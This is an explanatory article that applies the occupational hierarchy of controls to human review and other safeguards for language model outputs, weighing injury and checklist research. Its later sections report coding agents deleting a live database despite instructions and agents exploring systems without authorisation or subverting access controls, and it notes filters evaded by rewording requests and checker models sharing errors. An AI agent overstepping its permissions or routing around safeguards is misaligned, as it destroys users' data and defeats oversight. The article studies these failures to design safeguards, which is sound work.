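# The hierarchy of controls applied to human review of language model outputs

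## The hierarchy of controls and the rule that a human must review

The hierarchy of controls is a ranking that safety professionals use to choose how to protect people from harm at work. Its five levels, from top to bottom, are elimination, substitution, engineering controls, administrative controls and personal protective equipment. Measures near the top remove a danger or put a physical barrier in its way, while those near the bottom work only if people do the right thing each time, such as following a procedure or putting on a mask.

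Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluent text that is sometimes wrong, and many now also take actions such as running commands or sending mail. Organisations that deploy them commonly require a person to review what the models produce. SiliconANGLE (2026), a technology news site, described putting a human in the loop as the "knee-jerk answer" of companies that sell controls for AI agents. Such a rule sits near the bottom of the hierarchy of controls that safety professionals use. Few published works apply the hierarchy to language models, so this placement is mostly an inference from definitions that safety agencies wrote with factories and building sites in mind.

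A hazard is anything that can cause harm, and exposure is contact with it. A sealed drum of solvent is a hazard, but exposure begins only when someone breathes the vapour. A control is any measure that removes a hazard or lowers the chance or size of the harm. For language models, the hazard is a wrong or harmful output, and exposure begins when someone relies on that output or when it takes effect. The terms carry over fairly well, but a wrong paragraph, unlike a labelled drum of solvent, usually looks just like a right one. This is a large part of why organisations want a person to read it.

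### The five levels and the reason for their order

The best-known American version is the *Hierarchy of Controls* from the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a US research agency. One of its examples is a print shop that switches from solvent-based to plant-based inks, and the same shop can illustrate the other levels.

Elimination removes the hazard. The shop drops the process that needs the solvent, so there is no vapour to breathe. Substitution replaces the hazard with a safer alternative, here the plant-based ink, though someone has to check that the new ink has no dangers of its own. An engineering control keeps the hazard from reaching the worker. In the shop, a ventilation hood over the press draws the vapour away. An administrative control changes how people work, for instance by rotating staff so that nobody spends a whole shift at the press. Personal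 protective equipment is what the worker wears, in this case a respirator.

NIOSH ranks elimination, substitution and engineering controls above administrative controls and protective equipment because the first three limit exposure "without significant human interaction", while the other two need "significant and ongoing effort by workers and their supervisors". A training chart, also titled *Hierarchy of Controls*, similarly describes the upper levels as requiring a physical change to the workplace, administrative controls as requiring somebody to do something, and protective equipment as requiring workers to wear something.

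This claim is about reliability more than strength. A good respirator may filter air very well, but it only helps when worn, and workers often leave respirators off because they are uncomfortable. By the same logic, NIOSH describes a good engineering control as one that is part of the original equipment, that users cannot tamper with, that needs very little action from them, and that does not make the job harder.

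*Preventing Illness and Injury in the Workplace*, a 1985 study by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress, defends the order at greater length. Two of its arguments apply to text, though others, about the discomfort of masks and earplugs, have no obvious bearing on it. The first is that an instrument can measure how much a ventilation system protects people, whereas a manager who watches workers put on their respirators learns mainly how they behave when watched. The second is that a main control close to the source leaves room for a backup nearer the worker in case it fails. There is no room for that backup when the main control is already at the worker.

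Upper-level controls fail too. Ventilation stops when the fan stops. Substitution has a worse record than its high rank might suggest. Industry replaced petroleum naphtha with carbon tetrachloride, which turned out to be toxic, and by 1985 some of the replacements for carbon tetrachloride were also under suspicion. A badly chosen measure high on the list can protect people less than a well-run measure lower down, so NIOSH presents the order as one of "general effectiveness".

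### Where the ranking came from, and its variants

The hierarchy developed gradually and had no single inventor. In 1938 the American Standards Association published a standard for protective equipment whose commentary called it "obviously better to remove the hazard" than to protect the worker against it. For granite cutting, for example, the commentary favoured an exhaust system for the dust over a mask for the cutter. A 1947 textbook called respirators a last line of defence. By 1969 the text of the American respirator standard itself included the preference. Employers were to prevent contamination with engineering controls "as far as feasible" and to use respirators where such controls were not feasible or not yet in place. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace regulator, copied that paragraph word for word into its own rules in 1971.

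Those texts dealt mainly with dust and fumes. For accidents, the National Safety Council, an American safety association, had a similar list of four steps: eliminate the hazard, enclose or guard it, train people to avoid it, and give them protective equipment. Jensen, in *Hierarchies of Hazard Control*, also traces the hierarchy through two lists of strategies from the 1970s, one by W. G. Johnson and one by the injury researcher William Haddon. Johnson began with limiting energy, while Haddon's 1980 version put preventing the creation of the hazard first, a priority that later lists adopted.

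Employers resisted the ranking, mostly because of its cost. When OSHA reconsidered its lead standard, it estimated that compliance would cost the affected industries nearly $130 million a year with engineering controls and about $78 million with respirators. OSHA opened a review of the whole policy in 1983, and employers asked for the freedom to choose. The Office of Technology Assessment found that in hearings on individual standards, nearly every health and safety professional agreed that engineering controls were preferable, but many who represented employers argued that the principle did not apply to their own workplaces. NIOSH says engineering controls can cost more at the outset but tend to cost less to run, especially when they protect many people.

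Versions of the hierarchy in use today differ in detail. *New White Paper Discusses the Hierarchy of Controls* (Roberts, 2024) describes a 2024 white paper from AIHA, the American association of industrial hygienists, that treats the NIOSH pyramid as one form of a flexible idea and covers others for extremely hazardous substances, machine safety and ergonomics. All of them rank keeping a hazard out of the workplace above dealing with it later. *The Hierarchy of Controls as a Risk Management Tool* (Johnson, 2024) presents a version adapted from a 2021 American design standard, which starts with avoiding the hazard while the process is still being designed. WorkSafe Saskatchewan (2026), a Canadian safety body, uses six levels and puts "systems that increase awareness" between engineering and administrative controls. OSHA's noise rule is an outlier because it accepts administrative and engineering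 controls on equal terms.

Jensen's more basic complaint is that the usual lists sort measures into types and then assume that the types fall into order of effectiveness. He would keep only three priorities (eliminate the hazard, use engineering controls, use administrative methods) and leave the strategies within each one unranked. Methods that depend on people would still come last, but protective equipment would rank equally with training, good work design, and speeding recovery after harm, a strategy that most lists omit.

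These authorities all allow employers to combine controls from different levels. OSHA's *Hazard Prevention and Control* tells employers to combine controls when no single one fully protects workers, and to use interim measures while they develop better ones. Its worksheet *Identifying Hazard Control Options* (2025) notes that even a local exhaust system needs training and inspection. Jensen gives the example of a sign on the door of a noisy room telling people to wear hearing protection. The sign is worth having, but by itself it protects nobody. It needs earmuffs within reach, training in how to wear them, and someone to enforce the rule. OSHA also warns against controls that create new hazards, such as hearing protection that stops a worker from hearing a reversing alarm.

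### What a language model's output can be

The hazard in a print shop is easy to identify, but a language model's output takes several forms that differ in how much time people have to intervene.

The simplest case is text that a person reads and then uses or discards, such as a summary of a long document or a draft reply to a customer. Harm comes only if the reader relies on something false, so the reader is also the reviewer, even if no one has told them. The UK Government's *The Mitigating Hidden AI Risks Toolkit* gives the everyday example of someone who uses a generative tool to write a report at work and forgets to check it for accuracy or has no time to.

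Other text reaches people who had no part in producing it and may not know that a model wrote it. It may appear on a website, in a court filing or in a patient's record. A public chatbot's answers also belong in this group, and there is no time for anyone to check them before they are sent. Under UK government guidance of January 2024, which Computer Weekly quoted, departments should be confident in the human control at other stages, including full testing before launch, where the speed of response rules out human review.

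The output can also be an action. An agent is a language model that uses software tools, so its output may be a command to delete files or send a message. Such an output can do damage when the software carries it out, even if nobody reads or believes it, and some actions cannot be undone.

### Three forms of review rule

A review rule requires a person to check or approve a model's output before or after it takes effect. The three common forms of this rule are easiest to tell apart by what happens if the reviewer does nothing.

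Under approval before release, an output has no effect until a person accepts it. An editor must sign off an article before it appears, or a programmer must answer an approval prompt, a request to allow an agent's next step, before the agent continues. Under live monitoring, the output goes ahead unless someone stops it, as when a supervisor watches a stream of chatbot conversations and can take one over. Under later audit, an auditor examines a sample of past outputs, or statistics about many of them, after they have taken effect, and can correct mistakes and change the system to prevent them from recurring.

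Writers on AI policy have their own labels for human review. Human-in-the-loop usually means approval before release, and human-on-the-loop means live monitoring. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) adds human-in-command, which generally refers to a broader authority to decide when and how to use a system at all, and does not match any one form of review. Stanford Law School's *From Logging to Transparency* (2026) lists human-in-the-loop gates among the common proposals for overseeing agents, alongside technical measures such as logging, kill switches, limits on how fast an agent may act, and sandboxes (restricted computing environments). GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, likewise suggests adding human review of high-stakes decisions on top of technical controls.

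*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides human oversight by timescale. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs, such as when a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on one patient. Systemic oversight looks across many cases, so that a designer can notice a model's performance drifting and retrain it. Approval and live monitoring are real-time oversight, while audit is closer to systemic oversight. Audit comes too late for the patient whose report was wrong, but it can reveal things that no single output shows, such as a tendency to treat one group of people worse than another.

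The same researchers define human oversight as requiring people both to monitor the system and to be able to intervene. A signature on a form meets neither condition. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. They warn that badly designed oversight can create an "illusion of human control", in which a person is responsible for preventing harm but lacks the power to prevent it.

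### What the low rank predicts

All three forms are administrative controls. They work if someone looks, notices the error and acts on it. Software can add a technical barrier by holding a draft until a reviewer presses a button, but it cannot make the reviewer read the draft.

Hospitals already have a ranking for a control very similar to human review of model outputs. CMPA's *Action Hierarchy Tool*, from the Canadian Medical Protective Association, adapts a scale that the US Department of Veterans Affairs developed for choosing remedies after medical accidents. It lists double checks, where one person calculates a dose and another reviews the calculation, as "weaker actions", along with warnings, new policies and training. IHI's *Patient Safety Essentials Toolkit* (2019), from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, gives the example of a patient who slid off a chair in the shower. Retraining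 the nurses is the weaker response, extra staff for patients at risk of falling is an intermediate one, and a chair with secure straps is the stronger one. The institute regards weaker actions as often necessary but unlikely to be enough alone. Making review independent might improve it, since the scale counts a check as an intermediate action when two nurses each calculate a high-risk dose and the second does not read the first one's answer.

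If the ranking holds for language models, a review rule should protect less when reviewers have less time, pay less attention or have more work, and when managers lose interest. The ILO Encyclopaedia (2011), a reference work on occupational health, says that the effectiveness of work practices depends on how employers enforce and monitor them, and that the constant management attention is a significant cost. Reviews should also look better during an inspection than on an ordinary day. An organisation should usually gain more from limiting what a model can write or do than from adding another approver.

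The analogy may not fully hold. A ventilation hood can remove poisonous vapours without anyone identifying them, but catching a false sentence requires knowing what is true, and for some outputs a person may be the only available source of that knowledge. Jensen ranks administrative methods last because safety professionals normally consider people less reliable than engineering. That judgement comes from experience with noise, dust and machinery, and evidence is needed to tell whether it also applies to people checking what a language model has written or is about to do.

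## Workplace evidence for the ranking

Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues (2022) compared the measured effects of all the main kinds of safety control in *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, a systematic review for the Campbell Collaboration. Safety professionals had been ranking controls for decades, but the reviewers knew of no earlier review as broad. They searched for studies up to July 2015 and included 100, which evaluated 120 interventions. The review covers accidents such as cuts, falls and needle injuries but excludes diseases that develop slowly, so it tests the hierarchy on different hazards from the dust and fumes that the early standards dealt with.

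The main result agrees with the ranking. Engineering controls reduced injuries more than other approaches did, and they were most effective when nobody had to choose to apply them, a choice Dyreborg and colleagues call a "decision-to-use". A guard built into a machine works without that choice, but a hoist for lifting patients protects a nurse's back only if the nurse goes and gets it. Teaching and safety training were generally ineffective unless the employer did something else as well. Dyreborg and colleagues add that workers still need training to do their jobs safely, but they would not expect training alone to reduce injuries.

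### The size of the effects

Most of the review's results are odds ratios. An odds ratio compares the odds of injury with a measure in place to the odds without it, so 1 means no difference and 0.5 means that the odds halved. The 95% confidence interval gives the range of values that fit the data reasonably well. If that range includes 1, the measure may have done nothing. These are some of the results that Dyreborg and colleagues report:

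| Measure | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Tree-cutting machines in place of chainsaws | 0.27 | 0.14 to 0.52 |
| Engineering controls that need no decision-to-use (pooled) | 0.31 | 0.24 to 0.42 |
| Measures aimed at individuals and organisations together (pooled) | 0.62 | 0.40 to 0.96 |
| Teaching about hazards (pooled) | 0.90 | 0.56 to 1.46 |
| Enforcement of safety law, after one to three years (pooled) | 0.95 | 0.93 to 0.97 |
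| Back-safety training for postal workers | 1.11 | 0.90 to 1.37 |

Logging in West Virginia allows a comparison within one trade. Companies that used tree-cutting machines cut their odds of injury by almost three-quarters. A safety programme that gave company representatives eight hours of training, along with site visits and incentives, had an odds ratio of 1.00, meaning no measured difference in the odds of injury. However, the programme's confidence interval was wide (0.44 to 2.27), and companies that could afford the machines may have differed from the rest in other ways.

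Measures that depend on people sometimes worked. A Swedish telephone company tried four ways of reducing road accidents among its drivers. A campaign of meetings, films and pamphlets did not help, but the other three measures had odds ratios of 0.60 for nearly eight hours of practical driver training, 0.72 for a group bonus for avoiding accidents, and 0.53 for small-group discussions in which drivers proposed changes that the company had agreed to follow up. Some of the apparent benefit may have come from drivers reporting fewer accidents, especially when a bonus was at stake. Even so, the discussions did about as well as some of the engineering controls in the review.

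The review's categories do not match the five levels of the hierarchy, so it is a limited test of their order. Dyreborg and colleagues counted elimination, substitution and physical barriers together as engineering controls, so their results cannot show whether elimination works better than substitution. They also put double gloves for surgeons and a new uniform for New York firefighters in this group. Both are personal protective equipment by NIOSH's definition, yet both did well, with odds ratios of 0.33 for perforations of the glove barrier and 0.36 for leg burns. The fire department required all its firefighters to wear the uniform.

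Metalworkers in Norway had an even larger drop in injuries after their employer made eye protection compulsory. Anyone who ignored the rule got two warnings and then lost their job. Eye injuries fell at once from 6.09 to 0.42 per million working hours, and the improvement was still there ten years later. These are simple rates from one workplace, with no comparison group. But together with the results for the firefighters' uniform, they suggest that whether people can opt out of protection may matter more than whether it is built into a machine or worn.

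### Needlestick injuries

Dyreborg and colleagues regard hospital needles as a particularly strong example of designing out a risk. A used needle that pricks a health worker can pass on HIV or hepatitis, and an ordinary needle stays exposed until someone disposes of it. Safer needles come in two kinds. An active device has a sheath or other part that the worker must trigger to cover the needle after use. A passive device covers or withdraws the needle automatically.

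Either kind of device helps only if the worker picks it up. The worker decides which needle to use and, with an active device, whether to trigger it. A hospital can remove the first decision by clearing out the old stock. In two studies where hospitals did this, needle injuries fell by 51% and 80%. An 800-bed hospital in Texas brought in safety syringes but left the older ones within reach, and its injury rate fell by only 22%.

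The evidence about triggering is weaker. Dyreborg and colleagues pooled studies of all sorts of engineering controls that tracked injuries over time, and got an odds ratio of 0.55 for active controls (0.30 to 1.01) and 0.58 for passive ones (0.46 to 0.71). These figures are nearly identical, and the active one is slightly lower, though the researchers took them as a sign that passive controls work better. The much stronger figure of 0.31 for passive controls comes from studies with comparison groups, for which they give no matching figure for active controls. They also classified ceiling lifts for patients inconsistently, listing them in one passage among measures that work independently of human behaviour and in another among equipment that staff must decide to use. The case for "decision-to-use" therefore rests mainly on contrasts between individual workplaces, such as the hospitals that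 removed their old needles and the hospital that kept them.

The Needlestick Safety and Prevention Act, passed in the United States in November 2000, required employers to provide safer needles and other safety-engineered devices, involve front-line staff in choosing them, review their exposure control plans every year, and keep a log of injuries. Phillips, Conaway and Jagger (2012), in *Percutaneous Injuries before and after the Needlestick Safety and Prevention Act*, examined 23,908 injuries at 85 hospitals in ten states from 1995 to 2005. The injury rate had been rising before the law. In 2001, when the law took effect, the rate fell by about 38% (95% confidence interval 35 to 41) and stayed well below its earlier level through 2005.

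Before the federal law, OSHA had required safer practices around blood since 1991 and manufacturers were already selling safer devices, but Phillips pointed out in the University of Virginia's *New U.Va. Research Shows Federal Law Slashed Needlestick Injuries* (2012) that neither had produced the drop in needlestick injuries. After the law, hospitals switched rapidly to the new devices and OSHA issued more citations for violations. Legal force alone probably does not explain the result, because Dyreborg and colleagues found no convincing fall in injuries attributable to two American laws that relied on instruction, one for surface miners and one for teenagers driving tractors.

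A before-and-after comparison cannot show what would have happened without the law. Something else might have changed in 2001, such as how willing staff were to report injuries. The law also introduced the devices together with injury logs, annual planning and staff involvement, so the figures cannot isolate the effect of the needles. Phillips and colleagues conclude only that the law contributed to the decline.

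*Increase in Sharps Injuries in Surgical Settings Versus Nonsurgical Settings* (Jagger, Berguer and colleagues, 2010) compared injury rates in surgery with those elsewhere, using data from 87 hospitals in the same volunteer network. Outside surgery, the average injury rate was 31.6% lower in the six years after the law than in the eight years before it. In operating rooms, it was 6.5% higher. The same law and reporting system applied in both settings, but surgical teams had barely adopted safety devices, which were involved in less than 1% of surgical injuries both before and after the law. The comparison is a partial check on other explanations for the fall outside surgery. If changes in reporting or a general increase in caution had caused all of it, injuries in operating rooms should have fallen somewhat too.

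The check is only partial because surgery is unusual work. Surgical teams constantly handle sharp instruments, often without a clear view, and they report few of their injuries. In one survey that Jagger and colleagues cite, trainee surgeons had not reported 51% of their needlesticks. With so many injuries unreported, a small change in reporting habits could produce a rise of 6.5% without any change in safety.

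Safer options also existed for surgery. Suture needles caused 43% of the surgical injuries, and blunt versions were available for sewing muscle and other tissue below the skin. The American College of Surgeons endorsed blunt needles in 2005, but according to industry sources, their adoption rate in the United States was still below 5% at the time of the study. Nurses, technicians and trainees suffered 84% of the injuries, although the lead surgeon usually chooses the instruments.

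### Surgical checklists

Needle studies provide little evidence about rules. Many safety lists count training as an administrative control, but Dyreborg and colleagues treat it separately and keep the term for policies, procedures and management systems. They found only two studies of such controls. In one, small liquor stores that changed their cash handling, lighting and signs had fewer robberies, especially if they followed more of the advice. In the other, hospital rules on handling blood made no significant difference to critical care nurses' main type of exposure to infection. They judged this evidence insufficient. A review rule is a procedure, so the poor results for training do not settle how well it can work.

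Surgical teams have tried a checking procedure on a far larger scale. They confirm the 19 items on the World Health Organization's surgical checklist aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. The items include the patient's identity, known allergies and a sponge count. Like double-checking medicines, the checklist works only if people pay attention while using it.

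*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports the first large test of the checklist. The study followed 3,733 patients at eight hospitals in eight countries before the hospitals introduced the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. These improvements are at least as large as those from many engineering controls.

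These hospitals did much more than hand out a form. Each had a local project leader and the backing of management. The researchers told these leaders where their hospitals were falling short, and staff got lectures, written materials or direct guidance. Even then, teams carried out all six tracked safety steps for only 56.7% of patients, up from 34.2%. The study had no control group, and the fall in deaths was statistically significant only at the four hospitals in poorer countries, where the death rate fell from 2.1% to 1.0%. At the four in richer countries, it fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could be chance.

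Ontario then introduced surgical checklists province-wide, and its health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used them. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared three months before the change with three months after at 101 hospitals, covering more than 215,000 operations. The adjusted death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant.

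One explanation is that staff completed the form without doing the checks. Almost all of the large community hospitals reported using the checklist in 99% or 100% of operations. The Hospitalist questioned such figures in *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*, its article on an editorial that Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health wrote about the study. The compliance figures also date from 2013, more than two years after the last hospital had adopted the checklist, so they are a poor guide to what teams did during the study. Lack of preparation is a less likely explanation, since 97 of the 101 hospitals had run an educational programme or made some other special effort.

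Ontario also had less room for improvement. About 61% of the procedures were day surgery, and the death rate was less than half the starting rate in the eight-hospital study. The confidence interval for the odds ratio for death, 0.80 to 1.03, is consistent with a worthwhile benefit but not with a halving. The earlier study had no control group, so it may have overestimated the checklist's effect.

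Much the same checklist could therefore do anything from halving deaths to having almost no effect, and a hospital could not tell from its completion records how much it was benefiting. Results should vary widely when a control depends on how people carry it out, but two before-and-after studies in such different hospitals cannot prove that this caused the difference.

### The quality of the research

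Only 16 of the 100 studies in the Campbell review were randomised trials, and Dyreborg and colleagues rated 42% of the interventions as based on low-quality research. Even for engineering controls, they found strong evidence only for the first three years, and limited evidence of a small effect over longer periods. They often had no way to check for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish successes more readily than failures.

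Later research has not filled the gaps. In Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Occupational safety and health interventions* (2025), the research organisation RAND Europe examined 53 reviews published from 2015 onwards, including the Campbell review. It found that the evidence was sparse and the studies too varied to compare easily. Twelve of the reviews dealt mainly with education and training, and only four with technology and engineering. Only 18 of the 53 met a high methodological standard.

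Many of the underlying studies did not count injuries. In one review of 90 evaluations of safety training, only three measured accident or injury rates. Researchers more often measured what workers knew about safety, and few tested whether this knowledge led to fewer accidents. The evidence also has gaps at the upper levels of the hierarchy. One group of reviewers searched for controlled studies of technical measures to reduce noise at individual companies, a standard use of engineering controls, and found none.

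RAND Europe concluded that some measures work in some settings but that the evidence allows no general conclusion about what works across industries. This is more cautious than the Campbell review, which favoured the hierarchy, but the two teams had different aims. RAND Europe set out to judge the quality of the research and did not pool the effects itself.

### How firmly the ranking is supported

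There is good evidence that changing equipment usually prevents more workplace accidents than teaching people to be careful. There is much less evidence for the exact order of the five levels. Neither review directly compares elimination with substitution, or procedures with protective equipment, and the Norwegian eyewear rule shows how well the two lowest levels can work when an employer enforces them. It is plausible that a control works better when nobody has to decide to use it, and most of the individual cases fit this idea, but the pooled figures do not yet confirm it.

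A rule that someone must review a model's output is more like the surgical checklist than a safer needle. Its low rank in the hierarchy is a good reason to ask for evidence of which errors reviewers catch, not just a record that they signed off every output.

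## Where safeguards for language model outputs fall in the ranking

Safety agencies wrote the five levels for physical workplaces, but some software engineers have borrowed them. Hillel Wayne, in *The Hierarchy of Controls (or how to stop devs from dropping prod)*, applied them to an accident he had caused as a junior developer. He had two command windows open, one for a test system on his own machine and one for the company's live system. He typed a command into the wrong one, wiped the live database and had to restore it from a backup.

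Elimination would mean having no live database, which is hardly practical. Wayne finds this level most useful as a reminder to ask whether something dangerous is necessary. For substitution, he suggests giving developers a read-only copy of the data, so that a delete command does no damage. His engineering controls include permissions that forbid deletion and windows that log out automatically when idle. His administrative controls include a policy keeping junior staff off the live system, training videos, and a rule against having more than one window open at a time.

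Wayne observes that engineering controls take effort to break, whereas administrative controls take effort to follow. A developer who lacks permission to delete the database has to get it before doing any harm, but one who knows the one-window rule can do harm just by forgetting it.

He doubts that protective equipment has much use in software. His closest example is a red background for windows connected to the live system. A respirator is a separate object between the worker and the fumes, but anything between a person and a program is also software, so it is usually an engineering or administrative control.

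Engineering controls are also cheaper in software than in a factory. Wayne's team once had a rule to release new versions only at quiet times of day, and enforced it by adding a line to the release program that blocked releases at busy times. The cost objection employers raised against OSHA is therefore weaker here, at least for rules a programmer can write down exactly.

### Three questions for sorting a safeguard

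These workplace definitions suggest three questions to ask about any safeguard for a model's output. The questions and the table below are inferences from the definitions and have no official standing.

*Does the hazard still exist?* An organisation eliminates the hazard when it stops using a model for a task, because the model can then produce no wrong output there. It uses substitution when it replaces freely written text with something less dangerous. Wayne's rule of thumb, which he admits is imperfect, is that engineering controls can fail and substitutions cannot. Some solvents that industry adopted as replacements were toxic, which is a reason to be wary of the rule.

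*Does the safeguard work if nobody acts?* This question comes from NIOSH's reason for its order, that the upper levels need little human interaction, and from the Campbell review's idea of a decision-to-use. "Work" must mean stopping harmful outputs while letting harmless ones through. Without the second condition, a queue that holds every draft until someone approves it would pass the test, because nothing leaves it when nobody acts.

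*Can the person under pressure bypass it?* Wayne's release program had an override. If anyone in a hurry can use it, the team is back to relying on a rule. Construction safety has a similar requirement. *What is a safety 'control'?*, by Raheemy, Sherratt and Hallowell, describes a "direct control", which must stay effective even when a worker makes an unintentional mistake.

| Safeguard | Does the hazard still exist? | Does it work if nobody acts? | Can the person under pressure bypass it? | Level |
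|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping the use case | No | Yes | Only by using a model unofficially | Elimination |
| Approved templates instead of new text | In a smaller form | Yes | Only if free text is still allowed | Substitution |
| Read-only copy of data for an agent | In a smaller form | Yes | No | Substitution |
| Restricted permissions | Yes | Yes | Only by getting more permissions | Engineering |
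| Automatic source lookup that blocks false citations | Yes | Yes | Only if there is an override | Engineering |
| Output filter that blocks text | Yes | Yes, for what it detects | Sometimes, by rewording a request | Engineering |
| Second model that can block text | Yes | Yes, for what it detects | Sometimes, by rewording a request | Engineering, but weak |
| Typing the full name of the target | Yes | No | Yes, with some effort | Borderline |
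| Approval prompt | Yes | No | Yes, with one keystroke | Administrative |
| Sign-off before release | Yes | No | Yes, by signing unread | Administrative |
| Instruction in the model's prompt | Yes | Only if the model complies | Often, by changing the request | Administrative, by analogy |
| Staff training | Yes | No | Yes, by forgetting or ignoring it | Administrative |
| Disclaimer telling readers to check | Yes | No | Yes, by not reading it | Administrative, or protective equipment by analogy |

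Small changes in design can move a safeguard to another row. Software that blocks a letter because a cited rule does not exist is an engineering control. If it only highlights the citation, it is a warning, and someone has to respond. CMPA's hospital scale similarly rates tubing that fits only the correct connector as a stronger action, computer alerts about drug interactions as intermediate, and alarms and caution labels as weaker. Schwab's *hierarchy of controls* gives software teams a shortcut, which is to classify anything that engineers must read, enforce in code review or learn in training as administrative.

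Lists of AI safeguards often omit these differences. Stanford Law School's framework, for instance, puts both sandboxes and human approval gates under the principle of safety and does not rank them. An organisation could formally satisfy that principle with either one.

### Confirmation boxes, prompt instructions and checking models

Many programs ask for confirmation before a dangerous step. Wayne compares a confirmation box that accepts the letter "y" with one that requires the full name of the database. A developer who often deletes test databases gets used to pressing "y" and will do it on the live system too. If the developer is used to typing "local" instead, doing so on the live system won't delete anything, because the box there requires "production". Wayne treats both boxes as engineering controls, one weak and one strong, but says there is a case for calling the full-name box administrative.

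How well a typed confirmation works depends on the error. Requiring someone to type a database's full name before deleting it is a good barrier against a slip, such as typing in the wrong window. It won't stop someone who wrongly believes the live database should be deleted, because that person will type "production" correctly. Reviewers of model outputs can make both kinds of error. Having to type a recipient's name may stop an email to the wrong customer, but it will not reveal a false statement in the email. An office could also make reviewers type in the key figure from a letter, but a hurried reviewer would copy it from the draft. If the correct figure is already in a database, software can check the draft against it without any typing.

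An instruction in a model's prompt is harder to classify. Developers commonly give a model standing instructions in a system prompt, a text the model receives along with the user's request. This resembles an engineering control because no employee has to remember the instructions each time. Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, rejects that classification and calls the practice "Pretty Please" enforcement, since the model may not comply. In one of Baracaldo's examples, which is close to Wayne's accident, a coding agent deleted a live database despite clear instructions not to change anything.

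Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, classify system prompts more favourably, counting both prompts and training as controls that act before or during use. They say that when a user gets round a prompt, a control has failed, which is different from having had no control. That is reasonable for sorting measures by when they act. But the hierarchy sorts them by how much they depend on compliance, and a system prompt depends on the compliance of the model, which is the source of the hazard.

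A prompt instruction is therefore like a rule given to a worker, but without some of the means that employers have of enforcing rules. The Norwegian metalworkers who wore eye protection faced dismissal if they refused, but threats may not work on models. In the simulated society of AI agents in *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), the agents' behaviour depended more on their prompts and profiles than on the consequences of their actions, and deterrence could not replace prevention. Instructions are still worth writing, and Baracaldo recommends them as guidance, provided that a firmer mechanism enforces any rule that software can enforce.

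A second model that checks the first one's work passes the test more easily, because it runs every time and staff cannot skip it unless someone gives them a way to. *Using the Hierarchy of Intervention Effectiveness to improve the quality of recommendations* (Lan et al., 2025) describes a health-care ranking that places automation above rules, training and double checks. But a checking model is both automation and a double check, and it can miss errors for the same reasons the first model made them.

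Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often models make the same mistakes when choosing the better of two answers, using trusted labels to check their choices. Three leading models from different companies were right 91–93% of the time. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. By the researchers' formula, the three models gave about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges.

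Choosing a checker from another company may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more similar between models from the same developer, but a newer study found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between three Google models. Pairing a leading model with a smaller, openly available one reduced the correlation to 0.07, but the smaller models were right only about two-thirds of the time. Using a different type of automatic judge may not solve the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a decision model, a cheaper and faster type of system.

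These experiments compared judges with one another, but none compared a checker with the model that wrote the text. We can therefore only infer that checkers will miss some of the errors that writing models make. That inference is enough to put a second model near the bottom of the engineering level. An organisation that relies on a second model needs to know how many errors the model misses on real work, as it would for a human reviewer. Baracaldo advises against using the same model to guard itself.

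### Where the analogy strains

A worker who leaves off a respirator breathes the fumes, but a clerk who approves a wrong letter usually suffers nothing, while the person who receives it may lose money. The instinct for self-protection therefore does not make the reviewer more careful. The harm to outsiders can be large. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports that an older system, a model Michigan deployed in 2013 to detect fraudulent unemployment claims, led to false accusations against more than 20,000 people, some of whom faced fines as high as $100,000. Hospitals have adapted the hierarchy to protect patients as well as staff, so the ranking can still apply when the person at risk is not the worker. But personal protective equipment has no clear counterpart when that person is outside the organisation.

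Wrong outputs also vary more than the hazards in most workshops. *Controlling Large Language Model Outputs* (Ji, Goldstein and Lohn, 2023) distinguishes inaccurate information, biased or toxic text, and help for people with malicious aims. A filter for toxic language will let through a polite letter with the wrong payment date. Some rules are also too vague to enforce with a firm barrier. Baracaldo points out that software can enforce a list of forbidden words exactly, whereas researchers are still working out what counts as sycophancy, a model's habit of flattering or agreeing with users. Only a fallible method can control sycophancy, so some hazards have no reliable engineering control.

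Physical hazards can be compared by their energy. Raheemy and colleagues explain that researchers have linked injury severity to energy, and that releases above about 1,500 joules often cause serious injury or death. A direct control has to address a high-energy source. There is no similar unit for a misleading sentence, whose danger depends on who reads it and what they do next.

The most serious difference is that a capable model, unlike a hydraulic press, may try other routes when a barrier stops it and get round the barrier. Baracaldo cites evidence that an ordinary problem such as a missing file can lead an agent to explore systems without authorisation or subvert access controls. This weakens Wayne's point about effort, since an agent can make many attempts with little effort. An organisation therefore has to ask whether the model, as well as the staff, could bypass a safeguard, and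 should ask again whenever it installs a more capable model. Even a perfect barrier does not prevent harm from actions the agent is allowed to take. *Guardrails Between Agents* leaves such harm to the training and monitoring of models.

The ranking is also less exact than it looks in a table. Raheemy and colleagues found no agreed definition of a control in the safety literature. They cite an analysis of 66 publications and 21 versions of the hierarchy, which concluded that the order came from consensus or speculation. The injury studies support the broad order, but they cannot show whether an output filter, for example, belongs above or below a second model. Raheemy and colleagues also describe a British scheme from the Chartered Institute of Ergonomics and Human Factors that separates barriers, which are reliable enough to be the main protection, from safeguards, which only support them.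 The scheme counts cross-checking as a safeguard but does not specify how reliable a control must be to count as a barrier.

### A benefits office at each level

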